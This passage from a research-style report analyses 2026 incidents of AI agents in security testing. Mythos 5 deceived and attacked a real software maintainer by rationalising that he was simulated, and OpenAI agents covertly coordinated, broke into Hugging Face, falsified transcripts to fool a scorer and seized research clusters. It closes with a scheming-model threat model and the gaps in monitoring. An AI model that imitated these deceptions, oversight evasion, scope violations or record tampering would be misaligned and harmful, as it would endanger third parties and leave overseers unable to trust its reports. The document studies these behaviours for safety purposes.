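The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, they found a clear gap only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. One possible reason is that a model can think a person is probably simulated and still admit that someone might get hurt. Its answer about harm would then sound more certain than its view of whether the person is real.

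Across the ten models for which Järviniemi and colleagues report totals, 42% of runs counted as attacks. When a model stopped, it typically did not undo what Mythos 5 had already done to the maintainer. A customer whose agent stopped this way would still have damage to repair and might not know about it.

Between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In those runs, the model often added that the people or the environment were simulated. A reminder about real harm might help a model that hasn't thought about it, but probably not one that has already dismissed it as simulated.

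### The arguments Mythos 5 used

When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing the maintainer was fake. The project contained a file of instructions for Claude, which the model took as a sign that an AI maintained it, though many human developers use Claude. It also treated the year, 2026, as suspicious, as it had in the incident with the Python registry. It also argued, circularly, that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a proper exercise would never require an attack on one.

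Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often each model used them. Mythos 5 used the most, and all its invalid arguments supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers conclude that the model was probably engaged in motivated reasoning, most likely so that it could finish its task. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and arguments for the true conclusion would seldom have looked clearly invalid. The stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 reasoned worse than less capable Claude models that had the same facts.

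Two further experiments support the same conclusion. When the researchers told models to investigate the maintainer and report back, Mythos 5 said the maintainer was simulated in every run, while the other models mostly said it was real. The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after each turn of the attacks it carried out with all 16 clarifications. The longer it attacked, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help. A second model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during these attacks. It judged that the new evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs and supported a link in only one.

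### Attacks in 100 new scenarios

The replays all started from one unusual session. The 100 simulated exercises were more varied, though each began with a summary of failed attempts, which put the models under some of the same pressure. All eight models often looked into outsiders as possible targets, and all except Opus 5.5 sometimes went on to develop and test an attack.

The reasons models gave for holding back matter as much as how often they tried to deliver malicious code. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mainly said that going further would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly mentioned practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account. A model that stops because it can't get an account might attack more often once it has one.

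The replays support this. GPT-5.5 delivered no attacks in the 100 scenarios, but when a replay gave it a working account and an attack already under way, it often continued the attack. The comparison is imperfect because the replays also counted preparation as attacking. Opus 4.8's 8% attack rate in the scenarios may also be too low, since the model reached its length limit in 153 of 200 runs. It had created a fake identity in 27% of them.

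Models that attacked in these scenarios wrote about real-world harm more often than in the replays, in 40% of Mythos 5's attacking runs and 99% of GPT-6 Astra's. Some accepted the harm as a side effect, and some treated a routine message to continue the task as permission to attack. A customer who types "carry on" to an agent that seems stuck could therefore be approving an attack they don't know about.

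### Anthropic's parallel assessment

In an analysis published the same day as AISI's, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had not seen this kind of social engineering against real people in any earlier incident or internal test. It judged the incident about as serious overall as the one in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The model strayed somewhat less from its task this time, because it first tried what was allowed, but it was more dishonest.

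Anthropic also replayed the session without real internet access. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might get hurt. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when edits showed that it was dealing with real developers.

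Timing probably explains why the 13% seems to conflict with AISI's finding that facts about the maintainer changed nothing. Anthropic made the edit that produced the 13% before the attack had begun, whereas AISI made its edits when the model had a working account and was about to submit its code. Anthropic's late replays give nearly the same result as AISI's.

Timing could also explain an apparent disagreement about newer models. Anthropic found that several of them, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays, but AISI found that Mythos 5.1 often continued one. Perhaps some newer models rarely start such an attack but will continue one that another model started. If so, companies should be careful about letting a new model take over an older model's unfinished work, which may include a harmful plan.

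Anthropic again suggests that momentum keeps an attack going. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the alignment training used for Mythos 5 may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Both explanations could be right. AISI's replays began from a summary, so if momentum is the cause, a written plan seems to be enough to sustain it. Anthropic and AISI disagree more about why newer models attack less. AISI is unwilling to credit better training while those models are also more suspicious of tests.

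Both methods have weaknesses. In Anthropic's longer replays, a Claude model made up the command results, and the newer models were continuing a session that Mythos 5 had begun. Anthropic also relied on automated classifiers that it could not fully check by hand. AISI lacked the information about training it needed to test its explanation. But the two teams used different edits at different points in the session, and both found that Mythos 5 rarely stops once it has started. This is strong evidence for that finding, at least for this attack.

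Anthropic adds that Fable 5's safeguards would have flagged the behaviour immediately if they had been on. This is reassuring for ordinary customers, but it doesn't help a defender who is given access without those safeguards.

### Asking a model what it intends to do

In AISI's replays, asking Mythos 5 whether its plan was in scope and whether it could hurt anyone would not have helped a defender predict what it did. Its answers improved as the researchers added facts, but it kept attacking in every run.

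In AISI's main comparison, however, the researchers either asked the questions or let the model continue, so the copy that answered was not the copy that acted. The comparison therefore does not show a model condemning an attack and then carrying it out in the same session. If the answer had stayed in the session, it might have restrained the model. Anthropic's early edit suggests that this could work before an attack starts, but it is less likely to work afterwards. In the Python registry incident, when researchers asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, the model usually withdrew the admission.

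The defender should therefore ask the agent early, and be ready to act on a bad answer. If an agent testing a hospital's network says its next step would affect a supplier, the defender should stop the agent or forbid the step, because the agent may go ahead even after admitting this. If the agent instead says the supplier's server is part of the exercise, the defender still needs to check. Mythos 5 gave such assurances very confidently, and became more likely to give them as the attack went on.

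Good answers from a model are even less useful as evidence of its trustworthiness if it may be scheming. As far as anyone can tell, the models in AISI's replays did not plan the contradiction between what they said and what they did. A scheming model would know which answer the defender wanted and give it deliberately. A trustworthy model would give the same answer, and a reckless one might too, so the defender could not tell the three apart by asking.

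Questions are more useful when the defender can check the answers. An agent can say who owns a server, which document lists it as a target and who approved the attack, and the tester can compare each answer with the client's records. A question of this kind, about exactly who had given permission, made Opus 4.7 drop its claim to be authorised.

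## Cooperation and falsified records among OpenAI's agents

The agents in the incidents at Anthropic and AISI mostly worked alone, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked together by the hundreds. OpenAI had meant to keep each agent isolated. The agents also spent much of their effort trying to falsify their records to show that they had followed the rules.

### A test with missing solutions

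The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. In each task, the agent has to use a given software flaw to retrieve a flag. OpenAI ran the tasks without its cyber classifiers and gave some agents enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate and never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using with more safeguards.

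Many of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. The agents had no direct internet access but could install software from a shared internal package store. Agents that got stuck explored the store, noticed traces of other agents there and turned it into a message board.

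Other agents had done the same thing during training two months earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's two August accounts.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note in the store asking for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store, and around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator access to the store |
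| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic crashes the store, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the messages |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials and break in |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
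| 19 July | Agents take over some of OpenAI's own research computers and set off an alert |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack and discloses this |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the alert of 27 June. The staff on call that day knew agents were using the store to exchange messages. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the crash a week later did not know the message board existed.

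### The break-in

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did after testing resumed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

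An agent with an impossible task started the main board by asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shared them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of those active on the board at the height of the attack.

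OpenAI reports in its technical account that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging system. Along the way, they used a stranger's account at another service to store material and broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the ones coordinating the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

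### Hiding from a check that did not exist

In July, OpenAI said the agents had broken in to get solutions to the test. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* describes how that account changed in August. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not do this. The agents therefore attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to get past a check that did not exist, and OpenAI concedes they did so "for no improvement on evaluation score".

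Some of the evidence about motive comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60 were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' work, though most showed some interest in both. A model made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully. OpenAI's technical report still emphasises the search for solutions. The difference matters because an agent that studies the scorer is trying to avoid being caught, which is a different aim from cheating by looking for answers.

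### How the agents worked together

One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to other agents, many of which passed parts of their work on to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents shared discoveries freely, even when sharing did not improve their own scores.

Some agents went further and risked their own tasks. Agents that were nearly out of budget volunteered for experiments that might crash them, so that the others could learn from the result. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to give it up, but agreed after other agents pressed it.

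The agents were often poorly organised. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. After a case of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

OpenAI attributes the cooperation to training. It teaches its models to work with other agents through an approved tool, and believes the habit spread to situations where the tool was missing. In one of the research model's training runs, agents became more likely to share data with one another without permission as training went on.

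Messages from other agents could also override an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after recognising that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to proceed. An agent trained to cooperate may treat such a message as a legitimate instruction, even though the sender has no more authority than the recipient.

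### The agents that held back

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that declined to take part at all after it judged another agent's activity malicious.

A second agent found a credential that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but held off because of the ethical risk. It kept using other Hugging Face credentials it had no right to use.

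A third agent had access to an email account and considered asking a researcher for a private dataset. It checked with the board first, and obeyed when another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. The agent that vetoed it posted under the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way in, so it apparently objected to emailing a stranger but not to breaking into a company. In AISI's test the same month, Mythos 5 was emailing strangers under invented names.

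A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none of them tried. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job. Others noted that they had no obvious way to report and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead.

OpenAI's agents had no reporting channel, which makes this result harder to interpret. In Anthropic's January incident, Claude Opus 4.6 had a command for giving up and tried it eight times. OpenAI's agents might have reported the attack if given a similar command for contacting staff. Outsiders can't easily test this, because OpenAI has shut down the research model.

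### What the agents falsified

An agent had falsified part of the record in at least 96 of the transcripts, or roughly 7%. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Many also wanted to erase older entries, but Wijk and colleagues found no case where this worked.

All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique. They did not find an agent that had used it to hide something important, though they caution that a subtler falsification would have been harder to spot. An earlier search for deception had missed even these entries, which were discovered only on the investigators' third visit to OpenAI.

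In the cases that Wijk and colleagues examined, the agents always wrote in their chain of thought that they were acting to mislead the automated scorer. They showed little interest in disguising this reasoning, even though anyone reading the full transcript would have seen the plan.

OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs "that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This seems inconsistent with the falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave to Wijk and colleagues. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record, but neither report explains the discrepancy. A customer investigating an agent's conduct would want to know which logs the agent could have changed.

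OpenAI also reported "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers". The reporters Satter and Seetharaman asked whether that meant there had been some attempts, and OpenAI did not answer. Wijk and colleagues describe a few weak examples, mostly aimed at Hugging Face. Some agents gave malicious changes dull descriptions that would have looked harmless to a Hugging Face employee. Agents reasoned much more often about getting past automated security checks, usually because a check was blocking their next step.

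### The takeover of 19 July

Six days after Hugging Face locked the agents out, other agents broke into OpenAI's own research computers. In one test run, agents got out of their isolated environment, took control of the machine hosting it and moved into connected systems. In a separate run the same day, agents based on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. This second model was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, but its later training was different.

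The agents gained full control of a research cluster, read 956 stored secrets and may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI found no effect on customer data. One agent solved its assigned challenge three minutes before staff began stopping the tests.

OpenAI's account of 19 July mentions no falsified records. Its timeline shows that systems agents had created on the cluster were deleted 26 minutes before staff began stopping the tests, but it does not identify who deleted them. If agents did, they might have been tidying up or removing evidence. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not cover that day, so the public has only OpenAI's account.

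### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, then twice more as they asked for better data. The first transcripts it provided contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, it supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To test how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to an agent in it. This is good evidence that they had nearly everything from the main board.

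The investigators could not read all the transcripts because most were very long, often millions of tokens. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and checked selected passages by hand. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which could have made its conduct look better than it was.

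GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the researchers don't believe it deceived them but have no way to confirm this. The major findings, such as the number of agents on the board, don't depend much on the model's honesty because the messages themselves survive. The finding that agents hardly ever tried to deceive people depends much more on the model's honesty.

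OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. It let the investigators quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

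Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only, and Axios noted that OpenAI's teams had seen agents breaking out as early as May. The investigation's official period began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators had no mandate to examine how training produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI responded.

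In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues raise another doubt about their own independence. They write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions and say they disclosed any removals by OpenAI that were important to those conclusions. They also credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked.

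That reply is fairly convincing about what the report contains, since the report includes the most embarrassing findings, among them the falsified records. It does not help with the matters OpenAI ruled out, where readers must rely on the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's technical report contains almost none of the models' own reasoning, although the shorter post published with it quotes some.

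### Permission that spreads

Cyber-permissive access assumes that a developer or customer can decide what each agent may do. In this incident, an agent could get a credential by reading the board, without being given one or finding one itself. If agents can communicate and are willing to share credentials, each effectively has every permission that any of them has.

Suppose a security firm runs one agent for a hospital and another for a bank, and both keep notes in the same folder. If the first agent writes down the hospital's administrator password, the second has it too, although nobody approved that. This can happen even if the agents run at different times. On 19 July, agents from one model regained access with material that agents from another model had left behind.

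Sharing also makes a low rate of misconduct less reassuring, because a rate measured on single agents is a poor guide to how a group will behave. In OpenAI's test, GPT‑6 Cyber went out of scope in 0.07% of runs when it had no safety instructions. If 1,200 agents each independently had that chance of straying, the probability that at least one would stray would be 1 − 0.9993^1200, or about 57%. If that agent then posted a working password, the others could use it instead of finding their own way in. The 57% figure is only an illustration, since the 0.07% rate comes from a test designed to tempt the model and the agents in ExploitGym clearly influenced one another.

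The agents that held back had little effect for the same reason. When one agent refused, hundreds of others still had the same credentials. A veto worked in the email case only because the agent proposing the email had asked for permission and was willing to accept the answer.

OpenAI has since rebuilt its containment and used its own agents to attack it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that those agents found, among other things, communication across isolated tasks.

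### Scheming or cheating

The best argument for calling this cheating rather than scheming is that the agents were trying to pass a test. Their tasks were impossible, they had no good way to give up, and training had rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI found that during training, one agent asked to recreate a software library had broken into where the original was stored and copied it. Another, which had to change the time on a social media post, took control of the machine to do it. Both earned rewards. The agents in the July attack discussed their plans openly in their chain of thought, and nobody has reported an aim beyond beating the scorer and helping other agents do so. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. That looks more like a habit that depends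 on the setting than a fixed hidden goal, though a scheming model might also behave better where it expected closer scrutiny.

The best argument for calling this scheming is that the agents knew the attack was out of scope and still tried to look compliant. They used a channel OpenAI had not approved, and much of their joint work was meant to make cheating look like honest success. Some also gave up their own chance of passing to help the group, so their aims were no longer limited to their assigned tasks. An agent that hands its notes to a successor before its budget runs out is pursuing a goal that continues after its own task ends.

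"Cheating" seems the better word for most of what the agents did, because even the sacrifices helped the group fool a scorer, and the agents made little effort to hide this from people. But the word can make the incident sound less serious than it was. The agents kept up a joint deception for days, divided the work and falsified records, and a group of scheming agents would need those same abilities.

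The examples from training show that the cheating was not limited to hacking tests. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the motivations of AI agents, said in Shepparton News' *OpenAI's network was hacked by its own rogue AI agents* that this made it more worrying, much as a pupil who cheats in every class is more worrying than one who cheats only in computing. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic and that this is a mistake. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

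The agents aimed their deception at a scorer because they believed it would decide whether they passed. On a paid security job, the client decides whether the work was satisfactory, often by reading the agent's report and logs. An agent that had learned to satisfy whoever judges its work would then have a reason to falsify those records for the client. A client could also overlook this risk by assuming that the deception was harmless because it targeted a scorer.

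## How a scheming model could misuse cyber access

Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents seem to have wanted only to finish a task, or to look as if they had. A scheming model would have a further aim and would hide it. The argument that cyber-permissive access makes such a model more dangerous has five premises:

1. The permission removes barriers that would otherwise stop harmful acts.
2. Security work brings a model close to vulnerabilities, credentials and critical systems, in a setting where offensive acts look normal.
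3. The model has the skills to exploit that position.
4. It might be disposed to do so.
5. The people overseeing it might not notice in time.

Premise 4 concerns how often a model would attempt something harmful, and the others mostly concern how often an attempt would succeed.

### The kinds of harm

Public risk reports describe the harms only in general terms. In April, Anthropic considered a model that works inside a powerful organisation and tampers with its systems or decisions in ways that make much worse outcomes more likely later. It examined six ways this could happen. A model might deliberately do poor safety research across many tasks, or sabotage a few important experiments. It might leave flaws in code for later models to exploit, or corrupt their training data. It might copy itself to an outside server, or keep running inside the company without permission or monitoring.

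Anthropic was considering risks at its own offices, but a security firm or its clients could face versions of most of them. The table separates what models have already done, in tests or real incidents, from what is still hypothetical.

| Harm | Observed | Still hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld or weakened findings | Mythos Preview submitted a deliberately worse answer in a test | A model hiding a vulnerability from the client who asked it to look |
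| Flaws left in code | Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a stranger's project | A model planting a flaw for a later model to use |
| Copying itself out | None in the published accounts of the 2026 incidents | A model running itself on an outside server |
| Running unauthorised inside an organisation | OpenAI's agents took over a research cluster for part of a day | Agents running secretly for weeks |
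| Sabotage of safety work | Gemini 3.1 Pro spoiled a training run in a simulation | Sabotage of real safety research |

Apart from Gemini, the models in the middle column were trying to complete a task or to hide how they had done it. Anthropic also reports that an outside partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview a research session that already contained small acts of sabotage. The model was more than twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to continue them. This shows some willingness to go along with sabotage that the partner had started.

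Withholding a finding is the form of harm best suited to security work. Anthropic argues that a model could do safety research slightly badly without anyone noticing, but that researchers would notice if it did so often enough to matter. In a security review, a single omission could be enough to matter. A client who receives a report of 40 real flaws can't easily tell that the model found a 41st. Cyber classifiers would not help either, because they are designed to detect dangerous activity rather than omissions.

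Anthropic judged in April that sustaining itself on an outside server would be hard for a model, and near or beyond the limits of Mythos Preview's abilities. It also thought that the benefit of catching a model trying this arguably outweighed the damage if the model succeeded. Much stronger models have appeared since, so that judgement may no longer hold.

### Whether the permission removes real barriers

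Like their predecessors, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so a hidden goal in one would also be in the other. The models in Anthropic's four incidents, AISI's test and the Hugging Face attack all ran without cyber classifiers.

A sceptic could argue that refusals never prevented scheming, because a model acting on its own plan has no request to refuse. On this view, training a model to refuse less, as OpenAI did with GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, would not remove a safeguard against scheming.

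This seems right about refusals, but it doesn't apply to the filters, because a classifier can examine an agent's activity regardless of whose idea it was. Anthropic stated that Fable 5's safeguards would have flagged Mythos 5's attack on the software maintainers. This is the best evidence that filters can stop a model acting on its own initiative, but it is only a company's judgement about its own product. OpenAI and Anthropic measured the effect of their filters using tasks that a user had set, and a scheming model might avoid whatever the filters look for.

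The incident record also makes the filters look more effective than they are. Testers usually switch them off, so long attack sessions with filters on are too rare to show how often such sessions would go wrong.

Filters may matter more as developers make their models more useful to defenders. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without its extra production safeguards. Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than the other models compared, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Preventing misuse of such a model depends more on the filters, which cyber-permissive access loosens.

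### Whether security work is a special position

An agent that tries a password it found in someone's files would look alarming in an accounting job, but in a penetration test it may be doing what the client paid for. Approved agents also work close to critical systems, since Anthropic's highest tier covers power grids and transfers between banks.

A scheming model might do more damage inside an AI company than at a security firm. Anthropic wrote in April that its staff used Mythos Preview so widely that the model had the opportunity to take most of the actions the company worried about. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use of its models than through customers' use. A coding agent at an AI company can affect the next generation of models, unlike an agent testing a bank's website.

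Whether cyber access puts a model in a position to do serious harm depends on how bad a harm must be to count. Anthropic gives priority to events that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Destroying a hospital's records would fall far short of that threshold, though it would be a disaster for the hospital. The April report also excluded customers' use because so few customers had the model, but Anthropic has since widened access considerably. The risk discussed here requires only that a model be able to do serious harm, and an administrator password for a hospital's systems is enough for that.

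### What the strongest models can do

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Eight months later, AISI published results from a much harder cyber range called Zero Energy.

Zero Energy tests whether a model can find its own way into an office network with no planted weaknesses, unlike The Last Ones, where the designers planted a chain of them for the player to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network's designers worked out how attackers might approach it and put the design through a security review. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models got in without human help in every completed run. The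 older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Twelve runs is a small number, but a model with a 78% success rate would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all of them. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

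These conditions make the result a poor guide to what a criminal could do with the public version. An approved agent's situation is closer to the test, because it also runs with fewer filters and often starts with access from the client. For clients who have a security team, the most important difference is that the test had none.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar jump in ability. Its FrontierCyber tests use real software and hardware. CyScenarioBench, which Anthropic used to compare its access tiers, tests whole operations.

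| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule this out. AISI says its results support the Critical rating that OpenAI has since given both Astra models.

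The zeros in the elite row and the empty control room in AISI's test are both reasons for caution. AISI had noted that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. A model can therefore score perfectly on a range while setting off many alerts, even though a scheming model would usually fail if it were noticed.

An agent that a client has let in doesn't need elite skills. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Current models therefore clearly have the skill to do damage from a trusted position, but it is much less clear that they could do it unnoticed. Mythos 5 failed to fool the strangers it lied to, and Mythos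 Preview did poorly on most of Anthropic's tests of covert ability. But those tests date from April, and scores on offensive security tests have risen steeply since.

### Whether a model would be disposed to do it

No published investigation has shown a released model pursuing a hidden long-term goal. Anthropic found no such goal in Mythos Preview. In its August report, Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that any model covered has severe, undetected misalignment that affects most of its behaviour.

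Finding no evidence of scheming after this much searching should count as some evidence against it. If every clean result could be explained as good hiding, nothing could ever count against the suspicion. Anthropic also argues that its newer models come from similar training to its earlier ones, which it thinks were too bad at keeping secrets to hide a consistent bad aim through months of heavy use.

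Anthropic's own tests show that such a search can miss a problem. Anthropic has four times trained a model to misbehave and checked whether its auditing methods would catch it. They caught the first three models but missed the fourth, which added bugs and flaws to code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. Monitoring of the model's work did catch the behavior, and Anthropic notes that the trigger didn't occur in the way its staff were then using their models. But Anthropic also considers the trigger plausible in real use. Security customers have their own tools and ways of working, so they could set off a problem that never appeared at Anthropic.

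Some of the other evidence is weaker than it first appears. Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in ability than earlier releases, so Anthropic gives the argument from continuity less weight than before. To check whether its training tasks might teach a model to seek power, the company also had an early version of Mythos Preview score each task out of 100 for this risk. No task scored above 18, apart from a few where the scoring failed and staff checked by hand. Staff also reviewed every task that scored above 5 and found nothing worrying. This is a sensible way to screen many tasks, but it relies partly on the honesty of the model under investigation.

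Anthropic concludes with "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. It acknowledges that such a tendency could exist without having appeared during the assessment. It thinks the model is less likely to have deliberately hidden one, because the model isn't good enough at hiding. If so, this reason for confidence will weaken as models get better at hiding, even if their aims stay the same.

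A model could also attempt serious harm without any hidden goal. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists actions such as escaping sandboxes, making up results and trying to cover their tracks. Anthropic thinks that if Mythos Preview did one of the things in its threat model, it would most likely do so to get around an obstacle. For example, it might bypass a security restriction in a way that left a permanent vulnerability, or start an unmonitored copy of itself because a permission was in its way.

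The premise is well supported for recklessness but only as a possibility for scheming, where it is the least certain of the five premises. A developer about to hand over a model with Critical cyber abilities still has reason to take scheming seriously, because the available methods would not reliably rule it out.

### Whether anyone would notice in time

METR's Frontier Risk Report is the broadest outside study of this question. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion, that agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, METR's term for a group of agents running by themselves without people knowing.

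80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* divides the finding into means, motive and opportunity. Under motive, it discusses why an agent would want more computing power, which it could want just to finish a long job. As part of the study, a METR tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining what a malicious Claude would do to run unnoticed. The tester found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic says it has fixed some of them and that none was as bad as the ones it already knew about.

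*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article from an advocacy newsletter, reports that METR thought agents lacked the judgement and reliability to keep a rogue deployment going through a serious investigation. METR did not conclude that agents could take over a company, but it expected their means, motive and opportunity to increase in the following months. METR wrote this before the summer's incidents, in which agents gained control of systems at OpenAI and people found and stopped them.

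Models keep getting caught, which is the best reason to doubt the premise. Anthropic adds a statistical argument that a schemer would find it hard to attack just once. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities and attacks on each one independently with probability *p*. The chance that it attacks exactly once is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), which peaks at *p* = 1/*n* and is only about 37% even then if there are many opportunities. So a model that is trying to attack once will more often attack either never or at least twice. Each further attempt gives the monitors another chance to catch it, and one detection would lead Anthropic to search for the others.

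The argument is good inside a company that can see all its agents, but it works less well across a hundred customers. If an agent misbehaves once at a bank and once at a hospital, each organisation may treat its case as a malfunction. Someone would have to compare the two cases to see a pattern, and the developer may not receive either set of logs.

Detection can also come too late. OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble in its test to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, The Decoder reports. The agents had carried out roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy took under six hours. Anthropic accepts that reviewing an agent's work afterwards is unsuitable for harm that nobody can undo. A security firm that discovers a leak of medical records the next morning can't reverse it, though it could restore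 a changed setting.

### Attempts and successes

A worked example shows how attempts and successes combine. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate the risk from any real model.

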